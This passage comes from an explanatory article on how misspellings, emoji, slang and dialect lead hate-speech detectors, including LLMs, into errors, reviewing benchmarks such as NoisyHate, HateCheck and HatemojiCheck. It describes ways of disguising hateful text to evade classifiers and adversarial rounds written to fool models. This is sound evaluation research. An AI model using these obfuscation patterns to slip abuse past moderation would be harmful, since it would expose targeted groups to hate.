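NoisyHate contains no harmless sentences, so it also can't show whether a detector catches altered insults simply by flagging every odd spelling. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, tested Perspective in 2024 on 50,000 comments, half toxic and half harmless, from the platform that supplied the Jigsaw dataset. Perspective missed 20.9% of the toxic comments, close to the 18.6% it missed among NoisyHate's originals, and wrongly flagged only 3.3% of the harmless ones. Those comments had no added misspellings, so it remains unknown how often Perspective flags a harmless respelling.

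The accuracy losses on NoisyHate are estimates for posts in which the writer has altered the most important word and written everything else in standard English. They don't apply to the average post, because that estimate would also depend on how often people alter the most important word, which NoisyHate doesn't measure. The dataset's labels are for toxicity, so the results concern offensive language in general more than hate speech.

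### Can spelling correctors recover the original word?

Ye and Le also ran four spelling correctors on NoisyHate and measured how often each one restored the original word.

| Corrector | Repeated letters | Missing letters | Symbols or digits | Capitals | Capitals with second word | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search suggestions | 0.698 | 0.751 | 0.322 | 0.934 | 0.954 | 0.755 |
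| pyspellchecker | 0.544 | 0.480 | 0.809 | 0.948 | 0.954 | 0.728 |
| Bing | 0.406 | 0.533 | 0.426 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.633 |
| NeuSpell | 0.294 | 0.550 | 0.448 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.583 |

The overall scores overstate how well all four correctors work. Ye and Le converted the output to lower case before checking it, so a corrector could pass most of the tests on capitals by leaving the word unchanged. On the other three kinds of change, the unweighted average score is 0.61 for pyspellchecker and 0.59 for Google.

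Pyspellchecker does surprisingly well for a simple program that ignores the rest of the sentence. It lists known words within a few letters of the misspelling, multiplies how common each word is by how likely someone is to mistype it that way, and picks the word with the highest result. Ye and Le suggest that it benefits from always guessing, while the other tools leave a word unchanged when confidence in a correction is low. Always guessing helps when every sentence contains an altered word, but on ordinary posts it would also "correct" names and slang.

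LLMs can easily correct altered spellings in at least the simplest case. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* tested whether a range of models could give the standard form of respelled English words, and most got every one right. Only the small Gemma 2-2b-it scored below 90%. But each prompt contained a single word and identified it as a variant, whereas a model correcting whole posts must first find the word that is wrong. The words in the study were also not disguised insults.

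### HateCheck's spelling tests, then and now

Like NoisyHate, the five spelling tests in HateCheck alter words that matter, but Röttger and colleagues wrote the sentences themselves. In December 2020, Perspective caught 76% of the 760 hateful cases with altered spelling and 95% of the other hateful cases. A BERT model fine-tuned on tweets that Davidson and colleagues had labelled caught 57% of the cases with altered spelling and 83% of the others. Another BERT model, with about four times as much training data, caught 47% and 73%. These comparisons are rough because the two groups contain different sentences.

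Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, ran HateCheck on three fairly small LLMs without fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of hateful cases missed in their tests and in those from 2020. The last row gives results for unaltered statements of strong dislike, for comparison.

| Change | BERT (2020) | Perspective (2020) | Mistral-7B | Flan-T5-XL | Llama-3-8B |
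|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 30 | 11 | 22 | 18 | under 1 |
| Letters missing | 41 | 26 | 24 | 19 | 6 |
| Spaces missing | 32 | 20 | 30 | 16 | 3 |
| Spaces added inside words | 56 | 26 | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 52 | 32 | 27 | 22 | 6 |
| None | 11 | 1 | 25 | 20 | 2 |

Mistral's misses have little to do with spelling. It also missed a quarter of the plain statements, so it would probably score badly on these tests even if altered spellings didn't affect it. BERT and Perspective, by contrast, show a clear gap between plain and altered text.

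Altered spellings seem to barely affect Llama-3's ability to catch hate speech, but the model also flags far too many harmless sentences. Melis and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 94% of the sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, and 71% of those in which people use a slur about themselves in a friendly way. A model that flags this much will catch most altered hate speech whether or not it can interpret the spelling. Melis and colleagues also suspect that Llama-3's training data included HateCheck, which has been public since 2020.

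Overflagging can't explain the high scores in the newest results. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four LLMs in September 2026 (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash). The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases correctly left unflagged, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. Perspective's 2020 results work out to 69%, because it wrongly flagged about half of the harmless cases.

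Wang and Song give no separate score for the spelling tests, but their analysis of Hy4 suggests that altered spelling was not its main difficulty. Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women, nine of which had altered spelling. Across HateCheck as a whole, when it missed an altered statement, it tended to miss the ordinary version too (the correlation was 0.55, where 0 means no connection and 1 means the two always go together). Hy4's explanations suggest a different cause, since it often treated hostility to women as a personal dislike but classed the same sentence about another group as hate speech.

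### Altered spelling in other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* tested a version of XLM-R in ten languages. The model had further pretraining on 198 million tweets and was then fine-tuned on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese.

The spelling changes that were hardest to handle in English were not always the hardest in other languages. Perspective scored lowest on the English spelling tests when digits and symbols replaced letters. In the multilingual test, the model caught 95% of such cases in French and Dutch, but only 72% in Polish. It caught fewer plain statements of strong dislike in French (82%) and Dutch (80%). Native speakers wrote the cases for each language separately, so some of these differences may come from the sentences rather than the spelling.

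The model caught 61% of hateful cases written in Arabizi, a common chat style that spells Arabic in Latin letters and digits, compared with 83% of plain statements in Arabic script. Romanising Mandarin made almost no difference, at 76.5% against 76.4%. Replacing characters with others that sound the same didn't visibly reduce detection either, at 89%. The Arabic scores probably overstate the model's ability, since it also flagged as hateful about 90% of the Arabic sentences that condemn hate speech.

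Korean offers more ways to respell a word than most languages. Each written syllable is a block of two or three letters, and a writer can swap any of them for one with a similar sound or shape. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected disguised text from sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com and turned the patterns into rules. To build their dataset, KOTOX, a program applied two to four kinds of change to each sentence in 2,294 pairs of one toxic and one neutral sentence. Three native speakers rewrote 500 altered sentences in ordinary Korean and came very close to the originals, so people could still understand the altered text.

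Detectors trained on ordinary Korean did much worse on altered spellings. XLM-R scored an F1 of 95.06% on the original sentences and 53.66% on the altered ones, which is little better than guessing, since half the sentences are toxic. After fine-tuning on altered sentences, it scored 89.57% on altered text and 96.30% on the originals. Most of the 41-point loss therefore came from a lack of altered examples in the fine-tuning data. But the same rules altered the training and test sentences, so the recovery might be smaller for disguises that the rules don't cover.

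Lee and colleagues also compared the kinds of change, using HateBERT fine-tuned on KOTOX. The figures are the share of sentences it labelled wrongly.

| Kind of change | Share wrong |
|---|---|
| Similar sounds | 0.27 |
| Similar-looking characters | 0.29 |
| Foreign scripts or words | 0.29 |
| Altered spacing or syllable order | 0.35 |
| Added symbols and emoji | 0.36 |

They conclude that models cope better with changes to letters than with changes to structure. The ranking is weak evidence for this because HateBERT is an English model with extra pretraining on Reddit posts. After the same fine-tuning, its F1 on ordinary Korean was 77%, compared with 96% for XLM-R, so many of its errors probably come from limited pretraining on Korean. A model that performs well on Korean might produce a different ranking. The categories also overlap. A sentence with four kinds of change counts in four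 rows, and it is unclear which change caused the error.

### Weaknesses that developers have repaired

Old results for commercial detectors can be misleading because companies update their services without changing the name. In 2022, Ye and Le rescored four sentences that other researchers had used to fool Perspective in 2017 and 2019.

| Change | Original sentence, then | Altered sentence, then | Altered sentence, 2022 |
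|---|---|---|---|
| One letter replaced in a swear word | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| One letter doubled in an insult | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| A full stop inside an insult | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Lookalike letters in a politician's name | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

All four altered sentences used to score well below 0.5, but in 2022 they all scored above it. The old version could be erratic. In the last sentence, changing the politician's name was enough to make it miss a correctly spelt insult.

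Four sentences are a small sample, and Ye and Le don't give new scores for the originals, so Perspective may simply have become more likely to flag any sentence. The examples had also been published, so the company could have fixed them one at a time. NoisyHate better shows how far the repair extends, and Perspective still scores 14 points lower on its altered spellings. Ye and Le published NoisyHate at a conference in June 2025, but they appear to have run the detectors in about 2022.

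## Why do emoji mislead detectors?

An emoji can replace an insult altogether, whereas a misspelling usually leaves most of the letters in place. An emoji can also turn a polite sentence into an attack without changing a word. If a detector can't interpret the emoji, little else in the text shows that it is abusive. Some kinds of abuse often rely on emoji. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), a ruling on moderation decisions at Meta, cites a study of tweets sent to professional footballers in 2020. More than 3,000 of the tweets were explicitly abusive, and 56% of those were racist. In 29% of the racist tweets, the abuse took the form of emoji.

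### Four jobs an emoji can do

| Job | Harmless example | What a detector must know |
|---|---|---|
| Stand for a word | "Taking the 🚂 to Leeds" | Which word the picture replaces |
| Add an attitude to a neutral sentence | "My brother is cooking tonight 🤢" | What feeling it expresses, and about whom |
| Soften or contradict a hostile sentence | "You're the worst 😂" | Whether the emoji changes the meaning or only decorates it |
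| Replace part of a word | "p🍕zza" | Which letter is missing |

Recognising what an emoji shows is often not enough to identify the word it stands for. For example, *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026) includes a test in which strings of emoji represent Chinese idioms, often because the words for the emoji sound like words in the idiom.

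Emoji that add an attitude to a sentence pose a different problem, because the detector has to interpret the emoji and the sentence together. For example, a statement that somebody's new manager belongs to a certain group is neutral, but adding a disgusted face makes it hateful, even though neither is hateful alone. Whether a cheerful emoji makes a hostile sentence harmless depends on the sentence. A laughing face can turn an insult between friends into a joke, but it doesn't make a call for violence against a group acceptable.

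Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Language of Harm*, used GPT-4 to label the role of each emoji in 9,285 offensive tweets from 2019. Few emoji were offensive in themselves. Most intensified the offence, softened it or had nothing to do with it, and the most frequent emoji in those three groups overlapped heavily, so a list of bad emoji would make a poor detector. Zhou and colleagues also sampled 1,000 tweets for each common emoji, and put an emoji in their highest category if more than 30% of its tweets were offensive. If 35% of the tweets with an emoji were offensive, a detector that flagged every tweet with that emoji would be wrong about two times in three.

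They then asked GPT-4o to replace the offensive emoji with milder ones, which it did in 7,142 of the tweets. Annotators rated both versions of a sample of 200. The average offensiveness rating fell from 3.00 to 2.58 on a five-point scale. It fell by 0.94 for racial and ethnic offence but by only 0.05 for personal attacks. The tweets that improved were mostly mild ones, since a strong insult in the text remains after the emoji is replaced. These results may understate how much emoji matter, because Zhou and colleagues used a RoBERTa detector to find the tweets. If that detector missed tweets whose only offensive element was an emoji, the sample excludes them.

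### What the model receives

People can see that 🎂 is a cake, but language models process emoji as characters, not pictures (Kirk, 2021, *Tackling online hate speech one emoji at a time*). They therefore have to learn what each emoji means from the words around it.

*Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) found no emoji among the 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary. By default, a heart and a disgusted face both become the unknown token. Some developers convert emoji into words before classification, which gives BERT text it can process. Deleting them is riskier. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of Bangla hate speech, found that models that remove emoji tend to misclassify the posts that depend on them.

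Detectors may also see few emoji in hateful training examples. Kirk and colleagues found emoji in only 7.4% of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had labelled as hateful, or roughly 100 tweets. A model trained on this data would have had few chances to learn which emoji signal hate, even if its vocabulary included every emoji.

### How HatemojiCheck works

HatemojiCheck is a set of 3,930 short English statements that tests these abilities separately. To find out how people use emoji in abuse, Kirk and colleagues spent two weeks searching Twitter for pairs of potentially hateful emoji and words, then sorted a sample of 3,295 tweets into types. They wrote sentence templates for seven types and filled them in for six groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people and Muslims. Three annotators labelled every statement, and Kirk and colleagues replaced 119 that were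 ambiguous or unrealistic.

The 2,126 original statements all contain emoji and are all hateful. The other 1,804 are contrasts, which change an original as little as possible:

- **A different target (314 cases).** The statement attacks something other than a protected group, so it is not hate speech.
- **The opposite sentiment (902 cases).** A friendly word or emoji replaces the hostile one, or the statement objects to a slur instead of using it. These are not hateful either.
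- **No emoji (588 cases).** Words replace the emoji, or the emoji simply disappears. The statement stays hateful unless the emoji was the only hostile part.

Kirk and colleagues tested two existing detectors. One was Perspective, with a threshold of 0.5 on its score for attacks on identity. The other, the academic baseline, was a version of DeBERTa, an encoder related to BERT. It was fine-tuned on about 469,000 entries from 11 datasets and on four further rounds of text written to fool it, but its training data contained few emoji.

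The table gives accuracy on the original statements, then on the versions without emoji.

| What the emoji does | Original cases | Perspective | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a threatening verb | 300 | 0.94, 1.00 | 0.85, 0.95 |
| Replaces the identity term | 120 | 0.14, 0.98 | 0.33, 0.98 |
| Replaces a hostile description | 260 | 0.92, 0.98 | 0.83, 1.00 |
| Two emoji replace the identity term and the verb or description | 288 | 0.00, 0.97 | 0.03, 1.00 |
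| Adds hostility to a neutral statement | 288 | 0.73, 0.35* | 0.69, 0.48* |
| Adds a cheerful note to a hateful statement | 440 | 0.93, 0.93 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Replaces part of a word | 430 | 0.59, 0.61 | 0.85, 0.99 |

*Without the emoji these statements are harmless, so the second figure is the share that the detector correctly left unflagged.

Both detectors miss most hateful statements when an emoji replaces the name of the group. Perspective caught 98% of the statements when they were written entirely in words, but only 14% when an emoji replaced the group's name. It caught none of the 288 statements when a second emoji also replaced the verb or description.

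Perspective scored low in the last row because most of these statements contain slurs, and it missed many slurs even in ordinary spelling. It caught 59% of the statements with an emoji inside a word and only 61% with the word written out, so the emoji made almost no difference. The baseline recognized the slurs, but its score fell 14 points with the emoji.

The identity result is dramatic, but its 120 cases use only 20 templates and six emoji, one for each group. A detector that could interpret just those six emoji would do far better on these cases but would still miss any others that people use.

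### The emoji difference

Kirk and colleagues summarise the loss with a measure they call the emoji difference:

emoji difference = accuracy on the original emoji cases − accuracy on the no-emoji versions

For Perspective this is 0.664 − 0.823 = −0.159, and for the baseline it is 0.717 − 0.934 = −0.217. A negative number means the detector does worse with emoji. The baseline beat Perspective on both sets of cases, despite its bigger loss. Its high score on words left more room for its score to drop.

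The overall figure also understates the problem because it includes the test in which an emoji adds hostility to a neutral statement. Removing the emoji in this test changes the correct label, so Kirk and colleagues give no emoji difference for it alone, but they still count its cases in the totals. Both detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the neutral statements, which lowers their accuracy on text without emoji and makes the gap look smaller. Without this test, the emoji difference is about −0.22 for Perspective and −0.26 for the baseline.

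Even the corrected average obscures large differences between tests. Perspective lost 84 points when an emoji replaced the identity term and 97 when emoji replaced two terms, but at most six on the remaining tests.

### Detectors that react to the identity term

Perspective scored 94% on threatening verbs written as emoji, but its classifications appear to have depended much more on the name of the group than on the emoji. When Kirk and colleagues replaced the threatening emoji with a friendly one and kept the name of the group, Perspective was right only 20% of the time, flagging four out of five friendly statements as hateful. When they kept the threatening emoji and changed the target to bigots, it correctly did not flag 94% of the statements.

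The same reliance on particular words explains some perfect scores. Perspective correctly did not flag any statement expressing love for a group represented by an emoji, because the word that triggers it was missing. For the same reason, it flagged hardly any of the hateful statements in that test.

The emoji's effect is clearest in neutral statements about a person's identity. The table shows the percentage of these statements that each detector flagged as hateful. The last column gives the baseline's results after retraining on about 2,000 examples with emoji.

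| Version of the statement | Perspective | Baseline | Retrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hostile emoji (hateful) | 73 | 69 | 99 |
| With no emoji (harmless) | 65 | 52 | 55 |
| With a positive emoji (harmless) | 53 | 45 | 15 |

Emoji moved Perspective in the right direction, but only slightly. It flagged 65% of statements that merely mention someone's identity, and adding a hostile emoji raised that share by eight points. The retrained model responds strongly to both kinds of emoji, but it still flags 55% of the statements with no emoji, probably because every new example annotators wrote had to contain at least one.

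### Training on examples written to fool the model

Kirk and colleagues called the new training data HatemojiBuild. It has 5,912 examples, half of them hateful, from three rounds of work:

1. Ten trained annotators wrote sentences with emoji, trying to make the current model give the wrong answer.
2. Two other annotators checked each label, and an expert settled disagreements.
3. The annotators wrote a near-copy of each sentence with the opposite label, changing either the emoji or a little of the text.
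4. Kirk and colleagues retrained the model, and the next round began against the new version.

In the first round, the annotators fooled the baseline more than 60% of the time. Their success rate fell by 24 points in the second round and by another point in the third.

| Model | F1, emoji test set | F1, text test set | Accuracy, HatemojiCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| After round 1 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
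| After round 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| After round 3 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Nearly all the gain came from the first round, and performance on plain text dropped by about one point. The round produced 1,994 examples, and 1,595 of them went into training. Because those 1,595 were a tiny share of the full training set, Kirk and colleagues repeated them 100 times.

The jump from 0.49 to 0.77 probably overstates the method's benefit a little. About a third of the emoji test set comes from the first round, when the annotators were looking specifically for the baseline's mistakes. HatemojiCheck is a fairer comparison because nobody chose its statements for their effect on a particular model. The gain there was ten points. For statements in which an emoji replaced the identity term, accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.83, and for those in which emoji replaced two terms, it rose from 0.03 to 0.79.

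Some of this improvement could be memorisation. In the first round, annotators often replaced identity terms with emoji, and they used three emoji especially often. If those three were among the six in HatemojiCheck, the model may have learned a few symbols rather than a general skill. But memorising identity emoji can't explain all of the improvement. For example, accuracy rose from 0.42 to 0.75 on statements where a friendly emoji replaced the threatening verb.

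The lack of progress after that is harder to interpret. By the third round, simple substitutions no longer worked well, and the annotators had moved on to irony, satire and mockery. Examples of implicit hostility rose from 74 in the first round to 275 in the third. HatemojiCheck consists of blunt statements, so it would not show any improvement on irony. But F1 didn't rise on the emoji test set either, and that set includes examples from the later rounds. Nearly 4,000 more examples were apparently not enough to teach the model the subtler uses. Kirk and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of a point or two between rounds may be chance.

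Retraining also made two kinds of error more common. The baseline caught every hateful statement followed by a cheerful emoji, mostly because it ignored the emoji. After the first round of retraining, the model caught 85% of them. A model that has learned to use emoji in its predictions can also be misled by them. On harmless words with an emoji in place of a letter, accuracy dropped from 67% to 62% after the first round and 49% after the third. That test has only 45 cases, and Kirk and colleagues suspect that harmless spellings of this kind are rarer online than hateful ones.

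### Do the results apply to current models?

HatemojiCheck is a minimum standard, because it can reveal a detector's weaknesses but a high score rules out only the ones it tests. Its statements are short, in English and written for the test, and they cover six groups and 36 of the more than 3,500 emoji that existed at the time. A program that flagged every statement as hateful would be right 68% of the time, and Perspective's accuracy was barely better at 69%. Two BERT models that read every emoji as unknown scored lower, at 58% and 55%.

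The scores also describe detectors from 2021. Wang and Song tested four much newer LLMs, but they used HateCheck, which has no tests of emoji-based hate. A high score on HateCheck isn't evidence that a model can detect such hate. The academic baseline was right on 95.6% of HateCheck's cases in 2021 but caught only 3% of the hateful statements in which emoji replaced two terms. Today's LLMs very likely do better on those statements, since their tokenisers can represent any emoji and they have learned from far more text.

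A model that can represent an emoji may still treat its variants inconsistently. About half of the 3,953 emoji now available include a skin tone. Li and colleagues compared skin tones in small versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and found that changing only the tone could shift an emoji's position between "good" and "bad" in the model's internal representation. Some tones, including dark ones, also took more tokens. The study didn't test hate speech detection, but a detector built on such a model might score the same gesture differently depending on its skin tone.

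### One emoji, several meanings

HatemojiCheck can give each statement a single correct label because it excludes ambiguous cases. In ordinary use, readers disagree even about simple face emoji. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in emoji comprehension*, asked 523 adults in Britain and China to match 24 face emoji to six emotions. Age, gender and culture all affected the answers. Women chose the expected label more often than men for four of the emotions, by two to five percentage points. Age had a larger effect for some faces. For surprise, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point per year of age, or roughly 20 points between a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old.

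Readers can disagree completely about what the sender of an emoji meant. In *Is there an intergenerational discrepancy in the comprehension and aesthetic preference*, a study of users of the Chinese app WeChat, middle-aged and older people often took one emoji to mean "goodbye", while younger people often read it as speechlessness, or even as the end of a friendship. A detector trained on labels from one of these age groups would learn that group's reading.

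LLMs may interpret emoji differently from people. *Irony in Emojis* (Zheng, Lyu and Luo, 2025) compared GPT-4o's irony ratings for 82 emoji with scores based on human ratings. Five Chinese students had rated how ironic posts on the social network Weibo were, and each emoji's human score was the average rating of the posts that contained it. GPT-4o saw each emoji on its own and rated how likely it would be to use that emoji ironically. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated (0.28), and GPT-4o's were higher on average (2.21 against 1.73 on a five-point scale).

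This is weak evidence that GPT-4o misreads emoji in posts, because the students rated whole posts while GPT-4o saw no posts. Culture may explain part of the gap, since GPT-4o was trained mostly on English, but the study has no English comparison to measure how much.

For hate speech, the most troublesome differences in interpretation are between insiders and everyone else. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) examines comments under one TikTok video with 70 million views. Some commenters used pictures of food and animals as code for ethnic groups, and some taught newcomers to use the code correctly. An annotator who doesn't know the code could easily label such a comment harmless.

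Knowing an emoji's coded meaning isn't enough to label a post correctly either. The Oversight Board examined how people used the monkey emoji in 150 of the most popular public posts on Facebook and Instagram between October 2024 and October 2025. Most often it accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users posted it as a racist comparison and others to point out racism they had encountered. Some users who appeared to be Black used it about themselves or as a joke. A detector that flagged the emoji whenever a post mentioned Black people would flag all of these uses, including the complaints about racism.

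Meta told the Board that it doesn't consider any emoji a violation in itself, because meanings vary between users and regions. In an April 2026 update to *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), the company wrote that more advanced AI would help its systems keep up with regional and fast-changing emoji meanings, but it gave no accuracy figures.

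## How do slang and dialect cause errors?

Slang and dialect mislead detectors in three main ways. A post may contain a word that is missing from the model's training data, as "doomscrolling" once was. It may use a familiar word in a new sense. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which meant ham before it became a political insult. Or how offensive a word is may depend on who says it. Friends insult each other for fun, and some groups have reclaimed slurs, which members use among themselves with pride or affection but which still hurt when an outsider uses them.

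Models tend to miss hate speech that uses new words or new senses of existing words, because they haven't learned to associate those words or senses with hostility. Friendly insults and reclaimed slurs tend to cause false alarms, because models strongly associate the words with hostility and posts seldom include information about who wrote them. A new sense could also cause a false alarm when it is positive, as in "these beats are sick".

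A new sense of an existing word may be harder for a model to handle than a new word, because the model already has a well-learned but wrong meaning for the existing word. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of how slang spreads on Reddit, identifies the reuse of existing words as a particular difficulty for LLMs.

### Training on slang dictionaries

Before LLMs were widely available, an obvious remedy was to train a model on a slang dictionary. Kolla and colleagues tried this in 2022 with about four million usage examples from Urban Dictionary, which anybody can add to, and 12,000 from the Online Slang Dictionary. They used three models:

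- **FastText** gives each word a fixed embedding built from its fragments. They compared a version trained on Wikipedia with one trained on the dictionaries.
- **BERT** came in its ordinary version and in one trained from scratch on Urban Dictionary.
- **BERTweet** had already learned from 873 million tweets. They gave one version further training on both dictionaries.

Each model then learned three tasks from labelled tweets. The table gives F1.

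| Model | Sentiment | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.710 | 0.620 | 0.550 |
| FastText, dictionaries | 0.642 | 0.680 | 0.540 |
| BERT | 0.558 | 0.743 | 0.495 |
| BERT, Urban Dictionary only | 0.648 | 0.744 | 0.461 |
| BERTweet | 0.674 | 0.802 | 0.675 |
| BERTweet, dictionaries | 0.650 | 0.814 | 0.675 |

The dictionaries helped FastText detect hate speech, but they made little difference to BERT or BERTweet on that task and didn't improve any model on offensive language. FastText's sentiment result is unclear because its F1 fell while its accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Pretraining on tweets mattered more than the dictionaries. Kolla and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries had so little effect because they give only three or four examples of each slang word.

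They also tested the models on filling the gap in "This place is amazing. It is ___". BERTweet predicted "awesome", while the BERT trained on Urban Dictionary predicted a full stop. Yet that model matched ordinary BERT at detecting hate speech. It probably learned most of what the task required from the 8,000 labelled tweets used for fine-tuning, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can interpret slang.

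### What large language models know of slang

LLMs can recognize a fair amount of slang without a dictionary. In *Toward Informal Language Processing*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected sentences from the subtitles of 100 British and American films and tested whether models could tell which ones contained slang. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 84.4% with no training on the task, about the same as a RoBERTa model trained on it (84.2%). A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 90.1%. Identifying the slang word itself was harder, and GPT-4's F1 of 64.1% was below RoBERTa's 71.4%, partly because the GPT models often failed to follow the required answer format.

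*How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) concludes from such studies that LLMs have some structural knowledge of slang. But moderation also requires understanding what the slang means. Sun and colleagues point out that "blazing" can mean "excellent" in American slang and express anger in British slang, so a model could recognise the word as slang and still misread the sentence.

Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, ran a test closer to moderation. They collected 100 expressions used by children born since 2010 and compared how well four LLMs, 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators understood them. The table shows the percentage of answers judged correct on what an expression means, how its meaning varies between platforms, and what harm it could cause.

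| Group or model | Meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Moderators | 72 | 45 | 38 |
| Parents | 68 | 42 | 35 |
| Claude | 68 | 56 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 64 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemini | 62 | 49 | 36 |
| Llama 3 | 58 | 42 | 33 |

The LLMs did about as well as the adults who would otherwise do the job, and three of the four beat the moderators on context. The children did better partly because the expected answers were interpretations that young people had approved. The models also saw each expression without the conversation around it. "Let him cook" can be encouragement or mockery in a gaming chat, and only the surrounding messages show which. The last column therefore measures whether a model can list the harms that children associate with a phrase, not whether it can spot a bullying message.

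Adults and young people can also disagree about what counts as abuse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, asked 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 to identify remarks that they found toxic but adults had judged harmless. A detector trained on adults' labels learns to let such remarks through. LLMs handled these remarks better than older detectors, especially when the prompt included details such as whether the speaker was a relative or a stranger. However, they tended to exaggerate the risk.

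Cost limits the use of the best models. *From Utterances to Networks* needed to search roughly 100 million Reddit posts for slang, so it considered only small open LLMs and chose a version of Gemma 4.

### How slang changes after training

A detector's training data stops at a certain date, while people keep changing how they write. Researchers usually miss this problem because they split a dataset at random, and so train and test on posts from the same months. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) compared this approach with a more realistic test, using 256,173 comments sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020 and the moderators' decisions to publish or reject them. One classifier learned from comments written before November 2019, and the other from the same number of comments drawn from the whole period. Both then labelled unseen comments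 from November 2019 onwards.

| Test comments | F1, trained on whole period | F1, trained on older comments |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 |
| All eight months | 0.632 | 0.590 |

The gap grew from about four points in November to ten in June, but slang was probably not the main reason. Most of the new words came from the pandemic. "Corona" appeared 3,019 times in March and April 2020. The classifiers also relied on counts of 3,000 common words and phrases, so they ignored any word missing from that list. A pretrained model would at least have received the missing word in pieces.

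Pretrained models also lose accuracy over time. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) compared random splits with splits by date, which train on older posts and test on newer ones. With the split by date, RoBERTa's F1 was 16.9 points lower on tweets that spanned three years, but only 0.5 points lower on a dataset with a short time span. A RoBERTa model adapted to hate speech lost 12.9 points on the three-year dataset. Changes in topic may also explain part of the drop. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports that most of the sexist tweets in the three-year dataset concern a single Australian television show. A split by date could easily put most of those tweets in either the training set or the test set.

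Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, including several LLMs, on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022, and most other models declined too. The researchers suggest that models rely on older meanings of words and miss newer ones.

Most of GPT-4o's decline can be explained by hateful posts becoming rarer in the sample, which lowers F1 for the hateful class even if the detector is no worse. One small model labelled practically every post harmless, and its scores imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 error rates, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.63. Changes in language and all other factors account for the remaining drop of about three points.

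None of these experiments isolates the effect of new senses of old words. *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon that records the senses of hateful words over more than a century, could help researchers build a test that does.

### Why replacing words with dictionary slang is a weak test

Researchers can measure the effect of slang directly by using a program to replace ordinary words in a post with slang from a dictionary. However, most replacements, such as "blazing" for "excellent", don't affect whether a post is hateful, and the slur or group name that makes it hateful often has no replacement in the dictionary. If the program changes a deciding word in only 2% of hateful posts, recall can fall by at most two percentage points, even if the detector recognises no slang. This is one reason to distrust the perfectly flat slang scores of RoBERTa-OTA. Dictionaries also favour established slang, which is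 more likely to have appeared in a model's pretraining data.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues ran a better version of this test. They used 341 pairs of Reddit sentences in which the second sentence replaces one word with a recent coinage of the same meaning, so every pair contains a change. Six of the 20 models labeled the two sentences differently in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% of pairs and Perspective in 2.9%.

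But nearly all of these sentences are harmless. Judging by the scores of the models that never flagged anything, only about 6% are hateful, or roughly 20 of the 341. The test therefore shows that an unfamiliar word can change a model's decision even when it shouldn't matter, but not how often a model misses hateful slang. To measure that, researchers would need hateful posts in which people who know the slang have used it to replace the deciding word, along with harmless posts that use the same slang.

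### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a dialect with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Many but not all Black Americans use it, as do some other people. Two studies from 2019 found that detectors flag tweets in AAE far more often than other tweets.

Both studies used the same program to identify dialect. Its developers matched tweet locations with census data to learn which words were typical of each population. The program estimates how closely a tweet's wording matches that of Black or white Americans. The 2019 study by Davidson and colleagues selected users whose tweets averaged at least 80% on one of these measures, which gave 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five datasets and compared how often each classifier flagged tweets from the two groups.

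| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets found with a hate speech lexicon (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Random tweets plus lexicon matches (2018) | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
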